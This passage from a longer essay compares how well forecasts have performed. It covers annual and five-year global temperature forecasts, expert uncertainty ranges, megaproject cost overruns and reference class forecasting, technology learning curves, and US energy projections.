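| Year | Forecast range | Outcome |
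|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 0.99–1.23 | about 1.2 |
| 2021 | 0.91–1.15 | 1.11 |
| 2022 | 0.97–1.21 | 1.15 |
| 2023 | 1.08–1.32 | 1.45 |
| 2024 | 1.34–1.58 | 1.55 |
| 2025 | 1.29–1.53 | about 1.4 |

A record of five out of six is too short to say much about coverage, but the 2023 miss was large enough to be informative. The outcome was 0.25°C above the central forecast, more than three and a half times the typical error that Folland and colleagues had found. If forecast errors followed a normal curve with that typical size, a miss this large should occur about once in 3,000 years, but it occurred within the first 25. Either large errors are much more common than a normal curve implies, or something had changed that the forecasters didn't know about.

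Hausfather's own statistical model also missed 2023. In *Zeke's 2026 and 2027 global temperature forecasts*, a December 2025 post in the newsletter The Climate Brink, he applied the model to every year since 1970. All fell within its 95% range except 1992, when the eruption of Mount Pinatubo cooled the planet, and 2023, which he called "a bit of a mystery". Two misses in 56 years is about what a 95% range should produce. But he had fitted the model to most of those years, so it will probably do somewhat worse on new ones.

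Researchers disagree about how surprising 2023 was. Terhaar, Burger and colleagues (2025), in *Record sea surface temperature jump in 2023–2024 unlikely but not unexpected*, estimated that, at the current rate of warming, the sea surface would break its record by as much as it did in 2023–2024 about once in 512 years. Mann, Steinman and colleagues (2026), in *2024 global temperature record is consistent with model-predicted warming*, concluded that long-term warming and ordinary natural variability could explain the spike in global temperature. Both papers defend the models, but an event with odds of 1 in 512 has about a 5% chance of happening in 25 years, so it is hard to rule out that the assumed variability was too small.

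### The bets on 2026 and 2027

Forecasters will soon be able to check their predictions for 2026. The Met Office's *2026 outlook* (2025) gave a range of 1.34 to 1.58°C, the same width as before the miss. Hausfather gave 1.27 to 1.55°C and thought a new record was quite unlikely, but in April Hansen predicted that 2026 would be the warmest year on record.

Hausfather's odds of a record then moved steadily towards Hansen's prediction. According to The Climate Brink's *Why Hansen may end up being right about 2026* (2026), his method would have put the chance at 7% in March and put it at about 32% at the end of July. About 84% of the rise came from forecasts of a stronger El Niño, and the year so far had not been unexpectedly hot. By early November his estimate for Carbon Brief was 67%. His central forecast was 1.52°C, which was inside both December ranges but close to the top of his own.

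On 6 November the EU's Copernicus service put the chance that 2026 would match or beat 2024 in its own temperature dataset at only about 20%, according to Xinhua's *2026 virtually certain to exceed 1.5-degree Celsius warming threshold* (2026). Hausfather also gave less than 20% for that dataset, and his 67% was for an average of six datasets. The six differ little on how warm 2026 has been, but 2024 was exceptionally hot in the Copernicus data, so the record there is harder to beat. The year has stayed hot since then. Baddour (2026), in *Global Temperatures Surpass 2 Degrees Above Pre-Industrial Levels for First Consecutive Week*, reported on 30 November that the month was on track to be the warmest November on record.

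We can't learn much about a 67% forecast from one outcome. Its Brier score will be 0.11 if the record is broken and 0.45 if it isn't, and neither result would be surprising. Hausfather's forecast for 2027 is more confident, with a 96% chance that the year will be the warmest on record, at about 1.7°C. If it isn't, the score will be 0.92, and there will be good reason to think his model understated the uncertainty.

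In the summer, Berkeley Earth's team gave 2026 about a 12% chance of setting a record in its dataset. Hausfather put the chance at about 66%, mainly because his model used forecasts of El Niño for the rest of the year. If the record falls, Berkeley Earth will score 0.77 and Hausfather 0.12. If not, they will score 0.01 and 0.44. One case can't prove which method is better, but it is rare in disputes about climate for both sides to give a numerical forecast of the same event.

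Hansen's prediction is harder to score because he attached no probability to it. It also referred specifically to NASA's dataset, where Hausfather already thought in July that a record was more likely than not. Hansen deserves credit for the earlier call, and for 2027 as well. In December 2025, *Global Temperature in 2025, 2026, 2027* (Hansen, Kharecha and colleagues, 2025) predicted a record of 1.7°C for 2027; Hausfather's central estimate at the time was 1.57°C. Hansen's range was 1.65 to 1.75°C for the warmest twelve months, while Hausfather's was more than four times as wide, at 1.30 to 1.76°C for the calendar year.

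Even if Hansen is right on both counts, that would not show that his climate sensitivity estimate of 4 to 5°C is right. Hausfather now reaches Hansen's figure for 2027 from the past trend and the El Niño forecast, without assuming a high sensitivity. Earth's energy imbalance and temperatures in the years after this El Niño will be better evidence.

### Five years ahead

In 2020 the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the United Nations weather agency, forecast that each year from 2020 to 2024 would very likely be between 0.91 and 1.59°C warmer than the 1850–1900 average. All five were, though 2024 came within a few hundredths of a degree of the upper limit. The WMO had also given about a 20% chance that at least one of the years would exceed 1.5°C, and 2024 did.

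These ranges are wide enough partly because they are imprecise. The 2020 range spanned 0.68°C, nearly three times the width of a Met Office range for one year. For 2026–2030, the WMO forecasts 1.3 to 1.9°C, with an 86% chance that at least one of those years will be warmer than 2024. Hausfather's forecast for 2027 would fall well within that range. Successive forecasts overlap, so the series so far contains only a few independent tests.

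Predicting natural fluctuations over several years is harder. *A novel probabilistic forecast system predicting anomalously warm 2018-2022* took the warming trend as given and forecast that natural variability would add to it. The system had performed well enough on data from 1880 to 2016. But La Niña, the cool counterpart of El Niño, began in 2020 and lasted three winters. By 2022 the world was slightly cooler than the human-caused trend alone would have made it.

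### Experts' ranges

When there are no past forecasts to score, the uncertainty range depends on expert judgment, and experts tend to be overconfident, even physicists who measure constants of nature. *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants* (Henrion and Fischhoff, 1986) compared old measurements and recommended values with later, more accurate ones, and found that physicists had consistently understated their errors. In 1941, for instance, the recommended speed of light was 299,776 kilometres per second, with a margin of 4. The true figure is about 16 higher, four times the margin.

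Physicists could calculate the errors they knew about, such as the imprecision of a clock, but not the ones they hadn't thought of. They may also have looked harder for mistakes when a result disagreed with the accepted value, and stopped looking when it agreed. Estimates of climate sensitivity could be biased in the same way. Their range stayed almost unchanged for forty years, which might mean that Charney was right or that later researchers were reluctant to depart from his estimate.

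Structured expert judgement is meant to correct for overconfidence. Organisers first ask each expert for ranges on questions whose answers the organisers know but the expert probably doesn't. They then give more weight to experts whose ranges were well calibrated and reasonably narrow. *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment* (Bamber et al., 2019) used this method with 22 specialists.

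For 2°C of warming, the experts' weighted central estimate was that the ice sheets would add 26 cm to sea level by 2100, with a 5% chance of more than 81 cm. For 5°C, the central estimate was 51 cm, with a 5% chance of more than 178 cm. When mountain glaciers and the expansion of seawater are included, the upper end of the total exceeds two metres. The upper end of the IPCC's 2007 range for total sea-level rise was 59 cm.

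The wider range probably better reflects what glaciologists don't know, and the test questions at least reduced the influence of the most overconfident experts. But an expert who is well calibrated about recent measurements may not be well calibrated about the West Antarctic ice sheet in 2100. All the experts had also read much the same papers, and weighting their answers can't remove a belief they share.

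### Which ranges have passed a test?

Only the ranges for the near future have come close to being properly tested. One-year forecasts of global temperature have mostly contained the outcome, but 2023 suggests that forecasters should allow for larger errors than they usually make. The WMO's five-year ranges have contained the outcome so far, but there have been few cases to check. Between 2007 and 2022, the IPCC's regional sea-level ranges contained the outcome slightly more often than their stated probability, but this counts as a single test because neighbouring stretches of ocean rise together.

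Nobody has tested the ranges for climate sensitivity, for temperature in 2100 or for the collapse of ice sheets against outcomes. Good physical arguments support the narrowing from Charney's range to the IPCC's, but outcomes haven't yet confirmed it. Experts in other fields have often left out errors they hadn't thought of, so it would be prudent to treat a 90% range of this kind as somewhat less than 90% certain. The IPCC's 2021 range for warming between 2001–2020 and 2021–2040 can be checked against observations in 2041.

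## How reliable are forecasts of engineering projects?

Forecasts for engineering projects can usually be checked within a decade or two, so there are thousands of outcomes to compare them with. Engineers predict very well whether a finished bridge will carry its load, but badly what it will cost and when it will open.

*What You Should Know About Megaprojects, and Why* (Flyvbjerg, 2014) reports that the Channel Tunnel between Britain and France cost 80% more to build than forecast, after inflation, and 140% more to finance, while its revenues were half those forecast. Its owner had told investors that 10% "would be a reasonable allowance" for unforeseen circumstances. But the tunnel itself works, and the trains through it are fast and convenient. Bent Flyvbjerg, a planning researcher at Oxford, concludes that many very large projects succeed technically but fail financially.

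### Why bridges rarely fall down

Engineers can test steel and concrete in a laboratory before building with them, and most new bridges resemble many older ones. Engineers also don't need very accurate forecasts of a bridge's strength or load, because they can leave a large margin between the two.

Suppose tests show that a type of beam fails under an average load of 150 tonnes, with a standard deviation (the typical scatter) of 12 tonnes. An engineer estimates that the heaviest load the beam will carry in its lifetime is 80 tonnes, with a standard deviation of 15 tonnes. The average margin between strength and load is then 70 tonnes. If the two errors are independent, the margin has a standard deviation of √(12² + 15²), or about 19 tonnes, so the beam breaks only if the margin falls 3.6 standard deviations below its average. On a normal curve, the chance of that is about 1 in 7,000. Even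 if the engineer has underestimated the load by 30 tonnes, the beam will probably hold.

A safety margin protects against variation that engineers have measured, but not necessarily against something they have left out. The designers of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State allowed for the steady push of the wind, but not for the way it could make a thin deck twist. The bridge collapsed in 1940, four months after it opened. Critics of climate models worry about this kind of structural error, in which a model omits something important. But engineers could learn from the collapse and test later designs in wind tunnels.

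Budgets rarely have a margin comparable to the safety margin in a structure's design. Making a beam stronger may add little to the cost of a bridge, but few governments would approve a bridge at twice its expected cost just to be almost certain of staying within budget.

### The record on cost and time

Much of the modern debate began with a 2002 study by Flyvbjerg, Mette Skamris Holm and Søren Buhl. According to the journalist Andrew Forster's *Academics clash on causes of transport cost overruns* (2018), their sample was 167 roads, 58 railways and 33 bridges and tunnels, built in 20 countries between 1910 and 1998. The researchers compared each project's final cost, adjusted for inflation, with its budget when the government decided to build it. They found that 86% of the projects went over budget, and that final costs across the whole sample averaged 28% above budget.

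Demand forecasts were also poor. *From Nobel Prize to project management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) reports that, on average, railways attracted 51% fewer passengers than forecast. Road traffic was 10% higher than forecast on average, but half of the road forecasts were wrong by more than 20%. The average railway also cost 45% more than its budget, so a railway with both average errors would carry about a third as many passengers per pound as forecast (0.49 / 1.45 = 0.34). This is only a rough guide to value for money, because passenger numbers may grow after the first year and some journeys are worth more than others.

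Flyvbjerg's database has since grown to more than 16,000 projects of many kinds, including dams, computer systems and Olympic Games. According to Gardner (2023), in *Transcript of clip from Dan Gardner*, a little under half came in on budget, and 8.5% came in both on budget and on time. Only 0.5% also delivered the promised benefits, according to Flyvbjerg, in *Only 8.5% of projects meet or exceed their time and budget*.

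Even good forecasters would often miss one of three targets. If every forecast had an even chance of being met and the errors were independent, half of projects would meet their budget, a quarter would also be on time, and an eighth would deliver the benefits as well. The actual share on budget is close to this benchmark, but the other two shares are far below it. In reality, late projects are also likely to cost more, so with good forecasts more than a quarter should have met both budget and schedule.

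The popular claim that nine in ten projects go over budget fits the transport sample but not the whole database, where nearly half of projects were on budget. Yet strategy+business' *Why do large projects go over budget?* gives the average overrun as 62%, more than twice the figure for transport, so some of the other projects must have gone far over budget.

### A few disasters dominate the average

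Computer projects are the clearest example. *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (2022) found that they cost 1.8 times their estimates on average, although the most common outcome was close to the estimate. In the worst case, a job budgeted at $1,500 cost $425,000.

According to strategy+business, 18% of computer projects go more than 50% over budget, and their average overrun is 447%. These projects add about 80 percentage points (0.18 × 447) to the average overrun for all computer projects. If the projects in this sample are similar to those with the average overrun of 80%, the large overruns account for that whole average, and the remaining projects must have come in roughly on budget on average.

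A distribution like this has a fat tail, meaning that extreme outcomes are far more common than a normal curve implies. Human height roughly follows a normal curve, so nobody is twice the average height. The 2022 study identified a power law, a fat-tailed pattern in which each doubling in size makes an outcome rarer by a fixed factor. If that factor were four, overruns of 800% would be a quarter as common as overruns of 400%, and overruns of 1,600% would be a quarter as common as overruns of 800%.

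People who rely on their own experience can easily miss a fat tail of projects that go badly. If 18% of computer projects are in that tail, a manager who has seen ten projects has about a 14% chance (0.82¹⁰) of having seen none of the bad ones. A manager with that experience might reasonably conclude that the usual estimates are sound.

Overruns on nuclear projects also have a fat tail. *Quantitative Cost and Schedule Risk Analysis of Nuclear Waste Storage* (2019) found that about 20% of nuclear projects went over budget by more than 200–300%. About 20% took more than twice as long as planned, but extreme delays were less common than extreme cost overruns.

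Benjamin Sovacool and Hanee Ryu of Boston University published a broader study of energy projects in 2025. Laura Hurley reported for the university that it covered 662 projects in 83 countries, from 1936 to 2024. More than 60% went over budget, and the average project took almost two years longer than planned. The table combines Sovacool and Ryu's averages, as given in Power Magazine's *Beyond Traditional Controls*, with Flyvbjerg's for transport and the 2022 study's for computer projects.

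| Type of project | Average cost overrun |
|---|---|
| Nuclear power | 102.5% |
| Computer systems | 80% |
| Rail | 44.7% |
| Hydropower | 36.7% |
| Bridges and tunnels | 33.8% |
| Geothermal power | 20.7% |
| Roads | 20.4% |
| Fossil-fuel power | 9.7% |
| Solar power | −2.2% |
| Electricity transmission | −3.6% |

The studies use different methods, so small differences between rows may mean little, but the gap between nuclear and solar power is too large to dismiss for that reason. According to the Lowy Institute's *Why big projects fail*, Flyvbjerg and Gardner's book ranks projects similarly, with solar, wind and transmission among the most predictable and nuclear power among the least.

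Large energy projects did worse than small ones. The average overrun per project was 40.6%, but the projects together cost $1,358 billion against budgets of $812 billion, an overrun of 67%. The total gives more weight to expensive projects, so these must have had larger percentage overruns. Sovacool and Ryu found that the risk was disproportionately high for plants of more than 1,561 megawatts. Some of this may be due to the type of plant rather than its size, because nuclear plants are often very large.

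Overruns were also 37% higher in rich countries than in poor ones. Power Magazine suggests layers of regulation may be the cause. Rich countries may also build different types of plant or keep better spending records.

### Is the record fair?

Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui, two construction researchers in Australia, have called the 2002 study "akin to fake news". *Debunking fake news in a post-truth era* (2018) questions the study's methods and its explanation of why costs rise. They accept that overruns are common, but argue that Flyvbjerg and his colleagues exaggerated their size.

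One dispute is over which estimate to use as the baseline for measuring cost overruns. Suppose a government approves a road at £100 million, signs contracts two years later for £130 million, and ends up paying £140 million. The overrun is 40% measured from the decision to build, but only 8% measured from the contracts. Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui prefer the later baseline. They point out that governments make the decision to build at different stages of design, with no international standard for how detailed the estimate must be.

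Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues (2018), in *Five Things You Should Know about Cost Overrun*, reply that the right baseline depends on the question. The contract price suits judging the contractor, but a government needs to know whether the estimate it had when it decided to build was accurate. That earlier estimate seems the right baseline for judging long-range forecasts. The critics' point still matters when comparing countries, because a country that decides earlier will tend to have larger overruns even if its engineers are equally good.

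The critics also object that the 258 projects are a small and unrepresentative sample of those built in the period. The second problem is more serious, because even a small sample can show that overruns are common. Flyvbjerg and colleagues agree that their sample is unrepresentative, but argue that it probably understates overruns, because well-run projects keep better records and managers of bad ones have reason to hide theirs. This is plausible, but scandals can also attract auditors and leave plenty of evidence, so the direction of the bias is uncertain. Outsiders cannot easily check, because many organisations supply their data only under confidentiality agreements.

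Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui cite contrary evidence from the Grattan Institute, an Australian think tank, whose analysis found that 66% of Australian transport projects came in on or under budget. But the institute's researchers had no early cost figures for 68% of projects and assumed that these had no early overruns. They also removed 56 of the largest overruns from a database of 542 projects. Among 51 projects for which they collected data by hand, 65% went over budget, and the average overrun was 52%. Love's own earlier study of 58 Australian projects found overruns in 55 of them, even when measured from the contract stage.

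The evidence therefore favors the view of Flyvbjerg and his colleagues that large overruns are common. The exact frequency is less certain, since estimates range from just over half to 95% depending on the sample and baseline.

### Lies, optimism or honest mistakes?

The more important disagreement is about why projects cost more than estimated. Flyvbjerg distinguishes optimism bias, where planners honestly expect things to go better than they usually do, from strategic misrepresentation, where they deliberately understate costs to win approval. Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui put more weight on complexity and changes in scope. In their view, costs often rise because the project itself has changed since the first estimate, and blaming either error or lying leaves out many other explanations.

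The best evidence for deception comes from planners themselves. One told the transport researcher Martin Wachs that he had repeatedly raised passenger forecasts and lowered cost estimates to satisfy a politician who wanted a federal grant. When the project failed to meet the forecasts, the politician blamed the staff who had made them. Another planner told Flyvbjerg's team that planners often know a budget is too low, but high costs reduce the chance of national funding.

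These interviews show that deception happens, but not how much of the average overrun it causes. Flyvbjerg tries to fill that gap with a statistical argument. He reasons that if planners were making honest mistakes, they would overestimate costs about as often as they underestimated them, and their forecasts would improve with experience. In the data, however, planners underestimate costs more often than they overestimate them, and their forecasts don't improve.

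This argument is weaker than it looks. Eliasson and Fosgerau (2013) showed in *Cost overruns and demand shortfalls* that overruns can arise from the way governments choose projects, even if the original estimates are unbiased. Suppose a government can build one of three railways, each of which would really cost £1 billion. Honest engineers produce an estimate for each that is equally likely to be £0.8 billion or £1.2 billion, and the government builds the one that looks cheapest. In seven of the eight equally likely combinations of estimates, at least one estimate is too low, so the chosen railway goes 25% over budget. The average overrun across all eight combinations is about 20%.

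In this example, 87.5% of the railways go over budget without anyone lying, which is close to the 86% in the 2002 study. Costs can also rise by more than they can fall, since the price of a difficult foundation can triple but cannot drop by more than 100%. An engineer who prices every item at its most likely cost will tend to produce a total that is too low. Together, these two mechanisms could explain many moderate overruns, but neither easily explains why a fifth of nuclear projects go over budget by more than 200%.

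Flyvbjerg and colleagues accept that scope changes and poor ground conditions raise costs, but they argue that the root cause is bias, because planners know such things happen and keep underestimating them. This is a strong reply to anyone who treats each surprise as unforeseeable. However, if every unplanned cost counts as evidence of bias, it is hard to imagine what would count against the theory.

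A better test would compare planners with different incentives. Parra López (2026), in *Optimism Bias in Multilateral Development Banks' Infrastructure Appraisals*, found that the banks' estimates were accurate and showed little optimism bias, in sharp contrast to earlier findings for national governments. Bank staff presumably have the same psychology as government planners, so the difference probably comes from incentives, methods or the choice of projects. The finding fits Flyvbjerg's account of political pressure better than the idea that optimism ruins all large projects.

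Researchers can also follow the same projects from one stage to the next to see when their costs grow. Love, Sing and colleagues (2019) did this in *The cost performance of transportation projects*, using records from a public authority in Hong Kong. They present their findings as evidence against the planning-fallacy account. The planning fallacy is the tendency to forecast from the details of one's own plan while ignoring how similar plans turned out.

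### Reference class forecasting

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who described the planning fallacy with Amos Tversky, had seen it in his own work. He was on a team writing a school curriculum in Israel, and its members estimated that they would finish in 18 to 30 months. Someone then asked the team's expert how long similar teams had taken. The expert recalled that about 40% had never finished and that the rest had taken seven to ten years. The team carried on anyway and finished eight years later.

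The expert had the information needed for a good forecast but had not thought to use it. Reference class forecasting requires planners to use such information. They first find a group of similar past projects, broad enough for useful statistics but narrow enough for a fair comparison. They then work out how far those projects exceeded their budgets, place the new project within that distribution, and raise its estimate accordingly.

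In a 2004 report for the UK Department for Transport, Flyvbjerg and the consultancy COWI published uplifts, the percentages that planners should add to their cost estimates, for several types of project. A project has a 50% chance of staying within its P50 budget and an 80% chance of staying within its P80 budget. The table applies the uplifts to an initial estimate of £1 billion.

| Type of project | Past projects | P50 uplift | P80 uplift | P50 budget | P80 budget |
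|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roads | 172 | 15% | 32% | £1.15bn | £1.32bn |
| Bridges and tunnels | 34 | 23% | 55% | £1.23bn | £1.55bn |
| Rail | 46 | 40% | 57% | £1.40bn | £1.57bn |

Half of the past rail projects had gone over budget by 40% or less, so a £1 billion railway needs £1.4 billion for an even chance of staying within budget. For an 80% chance it needs £1.57 billion, and for a 90% chance, with an uplift of 68%, it needs £1.68 billion. (One example in Flyvbjerg's 2006 paper gives the P80 budget for a £300 million metro as £504 million. That is the 90% figure, and the P80 should be £471 million.)

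These budgets exclude inflation, so the government must add it. Planners should apply the uplift to the basic estimate, before any allowance for risk. If the £1 billion already included £200 million for unexpected problems, the P80 budget would be 1.57 × £800 million, or about £1.26 billion.

The uplifts are less precise than they look, because only about nine of the 46 rail projects went over budget by more than the P80 uplift. A budget set at that level is meant to have a 20% chance of being too small, but the true chance could be anywhere from about 8% to 32%. That range accounts only for sampling error, and the uncertainty is greater if the new railway differs from the old ones.

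The right percentile depends on how many projects the funder has. A city building one tram line may need the P80 because it has no other project to take money from. A ministry with dozens of projects can use savings on some to cover overruns on others, so Flyvbjerg's 2006 paper recommends the P50. The 2018 reply recommends the average, which is more accurate. For rail, the average overrun is 45%, only slightly above the P50 uplift, but for computer projects the average is far above the typical outcome. A ministry that gave each computer project its median budget would probably run out of money, because small savings on most projects could not cover the few very large overruns.

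### Does the method improve forecasts?

Its first practical use was on a proposed second tram line in Edinburgh. In 2004 the promoters estimated a basic cost of £255 million and added 25% for risk and optimism, for a total of about £320 million. The engineering firm Arup applied the rail uplifts and got a P50 of £357 million and a P80 of £400 million. Arup warned that even these figures might be too low, because the uplifts were meant for projects at a later stage of planning.

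Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui cite the Edinburgh tram as a failure of the method because it cost more than forecast. Flyvbjerg and colleagues reply that one in five projects should exceed a P80 budget, and that the planners later went back to conventional estimates. One overrun is weak evidence against an 80% forecast, but the same defence could be made for any single overrun, so the method needs to be tested on many projects.

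The 2018 reply refers to a dozen independent evaluations that favour the method and names nine of them, three by Jordy Batselier, alone or with Mario Vanhoucke. In a 2016 study of real construction projects, Batselier and Vanhoucke found that reference class forecasting performed best for both cost and time. This is encouraging, but advocates of the method chose which studies to cite. The strongest evidence would be a count of how many projects stayed within their P80 budgets after receiving an uplift at approval.

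Reference class forecasting can be well calibrated without being sharp, in the terms used for weather forecasts. Applying the same uplift to every railway ignores the difference between a simple line across farmland and a difficult one under a city. Flyvbjerg and colleagues therefore suggest combining the method with a conventional estimate, which distinguishes between projects, and using the uplift to correct that estimate's bias.

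Choosing the reference class is hardest for unusual projects. The 2019 analysis of nuclear waste storage had few direct precedents to draw on, so it added other nuclear projects to the reference class after finding that their cost overruns followed a similar pattern, up to about 300%. This provided more data, but the forecast then depended on storage sites continuing to behave like other nuclear projects. Flyvbjerg also acknowledges that past cases may fail to predict an outcome more extreme than any of them.

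People can also undermine the method. If promoters know that officials will add 57% to their estimate, they can submit a lower one. Contractors may treat a generous budget as money to spend, which would make the uplift partly self-fulfilling. Flyvbjerg therefore recommends tight contracts, independent reviews and penalties for people who consistently produce misleading forecasts. Without these, the method should work best for planners who want to be accurate.

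### When the product comes from a factory

Solar farms have a much better record than nuclear plants, partly because they consist of thousands of identical panels. A mistake in one panel costs little, and the manufacturer can correct it in the next batch. According to Power Magazine, Sovacool and Ryu found that learning reduced overruns in solar and wind power after 1976, but not in nuclear or thermal plants, where designs and safety requirements grew more complex faster than builders could learn.

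Repetition also makes it easier to forecast how the price of a technology will change over the years. Way and colleagues (2022) used learning curves to do this for energy technologies. In the usual form of the curve, the cost C depends on the total number of units ever made, Q:

C = C₀ × (Q / Q₀)^(−b)

C₀ and Q₀ are the cost and total production at the start, and b measures how fast costs fall. If b is 0.32, each doubling of total production cuts the cost by 20%. After ten doublings, total production is about a thousand times Q₀ and the cost is 11% of C₀.

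A learning curve by itself gives only a projection. To forecast the price in 2040, someone must also forecast how many units people will buy by then, which partly depends on the price. The curve could also flatten if materials become scarce or the design reaches a physical limit.

Experts have often been too pessimistic about technologies such as solar power. Way and colleagues report that energy models projected, on average, that the cost of solar power would fall by 2.6% a year between 2010 and 2020, and that no projection exceeded 6%. The cost actually fell by about 15% a year. Over ten years, the average projection implies a total fall of 23%, compared with an actual fall of about 80%.

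Meng and colleagues (2021) compared experts' forecasts for six energy technologies with the costs observed in 2019. Costs had generally fallen faster than the experts expected. Statistical methods that extended past trends did better overall, but they also underestimated progress in most of the technologies.

Some engineers hope that nuclear power can follow a similar path. The first two AP1000 reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia cost about $15,000 per kilowatt. A 2024 Massachusetts Institute of Technology analysis, described in Power Magazine, projects $8,300 to $10,375 for the next two and eventually $4,625. At a learning rate of 20%, reaching $4,625 would take more than five doublings of the number of reactors built, or over 64 reactors in total. The analysis projects faster savings at first because the design is now complete and workers have experience. That is reasonable, but forecasters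 should give considerable weight to nuclear power's poor record when estimating the savings.

The usual correction for optimism therefore does not suit every engineering forecast. In 2010, the models' forecast of the cost of solar power in 2020 was already far too high. A planner who added 40% to it, as one might for a railway, would have made the error larger.

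## Why do the two records differ?

Engineers know fairly precisely what load will break a steel beam, while climate models may give different answers about whether a particular valley will be wetter or drier in 2080. For this comparison, the common assumption that engineering is predictable and nature is not is correct.

The assumption does not hold for project budgets and global temperature. The 17 old temperature projections had an average skill score of about 0.7, which implies a typical error of about 30% in the rate of warming. Flyvbjerg and colleagues found that large transport projects cost 28% more than their budgets on average. Engineers' cost estimates for their own projects were therefore about as inaccurate as the temperature projections, some of which looked forty years ahead.

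The two records differ more in the direction and extremes of their errors than in the average size. Four of the temperature projections were clearly too high and three too low, whereas 86% of the transport projects went over budget. The worst temperature projection missed about four-fifths of the warming, while about a fifth of nuclear projects cost more than three times their budgets.

### Is the comparison fair?

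Climate modellers are excused for some wrong assumptions in a way that engineers rarely are. Hausfather and colleagues write that modellers "cannot be expected to accurately project future emissions", because these depend on human behaviour, technology, and economic and population growth, so they also scored the projections after correcting for errors in forcing. If a minister adds two stations to a railway, or the price of steel doubles, newspapers will still compare the final cost with the original budget.

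Correcting for errors in the assumed forcing raises the number of temperature projections consistent with observations from 10 to 14 out of 17, but the average skill score hardly changes because it rises for one group of projections and falls for the other. For the eight projections whose assumed forcing was significantly too strong or too weak, the average published score rises from 0.60 for temperature alone to 0.69 after the correction. For the nine with roughly the right forcing, it falls from 0.79 to 0.69.

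Wrong forcing therefore seems to have reduced accuracy, because the gap between the two groups disappears once the forcing is corrected. The nine projections scored worse after the correction mainly because they include the four from the 1970s whose two errors had cancelled out, and correcting the forcing removed only one.

Flyvbjerg and colleagues already make part of the same allowance for project budgets by measuring overruns in constant prices, which removes inflation. Suppose a railway has a budget of £1 billion in today's prices, the builders spend the money five years later on average, and inflation is 3% a year. If the railway costs 45% more than its budget in constant prices, the government pays £1.68 billion in cash (1.45 × 1.03⁵), but the researchers would record an overrun of 45%, not 68%.

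The choice of starting date also leaves some cost growth out of the count. Flyvbjerg and colleagues measure overruns from the formal decision to build, but they note that politicians have often committed themselves much earlier. Overruns measured from that earlier commitment are typically much larger.

Changes in scope are harder to adjust for. If the £1.45 billion railway included £150 million for two stations that a minister added, the original design would have cost £1.3 billion, an overrun of 30%. The 28% average for transport isn't adjusted for such additions, so the comparison with the corrected climate scores is still somewhat unfair to engineers. Researchers can reduce this problem by measuring overruns from the contract stage, when the design is more settled. Almost all the projects in Love's Australian study still went over budget on that measure. Changes made before the contract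 stage can't explain those overruns, though later changes might.

Engineers arguably have less excuse than climate modellers for inaccurate forecasts. Modellers have no influence over the world's emissions, but the people in charge of a railway decide how many stations it has, and experienced planners know that ministers tend to add to projects.

The right score also depends on who is using it. Someone choosing between two climate models, or between two cost engineers, should correct for conditions that the forecaster couldn't have known. But a finance ministry has to budget for the final bill, and a coastal city has to build for the sea level that occurs, whatever the conditions turn out to be, so the uncorrected score is the relevant one for them.

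### The human half of a climate forecast

Turning a climate projection into a forecast also requires forecasting emissions, and therefore population, economic growth, technology and laws. Hausfather and colleagues found that most of the old projections overestimated future carbon dioxide concentrations. In some, the concentration rose up to twice as fast as it actually did.

The US Energy Information Administration (EIA), a federal statistics agency, has one of the best-documented records of this kind of forecasting. It publishes projections of American energy use every year and regularly compares old ones with what happened. The table shows some results from the *Annual Energy Outlook 2022 Retrospective* (2022), which covers outcomes up to 2021. The averages combine projections for the next year with projections for twenty years ahead.

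| Quantity | Average error | Share of projections that were too high |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear generation | 3.9% | 63% |
| Electricity sales | 7.4% | 71% |
| Total energy consumption | 9.2% | 81% |
| Carbon dioxide from energy | 14.6% | 80% |
| Wind generation | 29.4% | 16% |
| Coal consumption | 36.0% | 80% |
| Crude oil price, after inflation | 45.6% | 33% |
| Solar generation | 46.2% | 20% |

Some of these errors arose because the agency's rule for its main projection, long called the Reference case, is to assume that current laws will stay the same and temporary subsidies will end on schedule. New laws have generally reduced the energy needed for each dollar of economic output, so the agency usually projected too much energy use. Congress repeatedly extended tax credits for wind and solar power, so the agency projected too little of both.

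Other errors came from events that EIA did not anticipate. Its *Annual Energy Outlook Retrospective 2025* (2026) explains that shale gas became much more productive from about 2008, and that the cheap gas then displaced coal in power stations. In some years gas production exceeded even the projection that assumed unusually plentiful supplies. The financial crisis and the pandemic also reduced demand for energy. Total energy use has stayed roughly flat since the mid-2000s, while EIA kept projecting growth.

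The EIA's measured accuracy got worse as more outcomes became known. Its *Annual Energy Outlook Retrospective Review* (2018) gives an average error of 11.8% for carbon dioxide and 19.6% for coal consumption. Four years later, these had risen to 14.6% and 36.0%. The comparison is slightly unfair to the agency, because the later review included the pandemic and more of the long-range projections could be checked by then.

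The two records can be compared more directly by testing each against a forecast of "no change". All 17 temperature projections beat that forecast on their central skill scores. Kaack, Apt and colleagues (2017), in *Empirical prediction intervals improve energy forecasting*, tested the agency's projections from 2003 to 2014 in the same way and found that "no change" was more accurate for 10 of 18 quantities. Several trends had flattened in that period, which helped the "no change" forecast, but the agency's model was supposed to anticipate changes in trend.

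These poor forecasts have harmed temperature projections less than one might expect, because carbon dioxide accumulates in the atmosphere. Its concentration rose from 370 to 404 parts per million between 2000 and 2016. If a forecaster had overestimated emissions by 15% every year, the projected rise would have been about 5 parts per million too large. With a TCR of 1.8°C, that would add only about 0.03°C to the projected warming. The error matters much more over a century, because differences between emissions paths build up.

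Global emissions scenarios have a better record than the American projections, at least as a group. In *Variability in historical emissions trends suggests a need for a wide range*, Pedersen, van Vuuren and colleagues (2020) found that carbon dioxide emissions had followed the middle of the scenario ranges for three decades. In *An assessment of the performance of scenarios against historical global emissions*, Pedersen, Santos and colleagues (2021) concluded that the IPCC's scenarios had not been systematically too high or too low.

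That is reassuring about the ranges, but it doesn't mean that anyone could have picked the right scenario in advance, because a set of scenarios can contain the outcome just by being wide. Large national errors may also cancel out in the global total, if coal use unexpectedly falls in one country and rises in another.

### Building a range from past errors

The EIA publishes alternatives to its main projection that assume, for example, higher or lower economic growth or oil prices. Kaack and colleagues found that the range between the highest and lowest projections contained the actual outcome only 14% of the time, though readers could easily mistake it for a range of likely outcomes.

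The agency had never said how often the outcome should fall inside the gap. Each alternative usually changes only one or a few assumptions, but growth, prices and laws can all change at once. The gap is therefore useful for showing how sensitive the model is to particular assumptions, but it is a poor measure of the total uncertainty.

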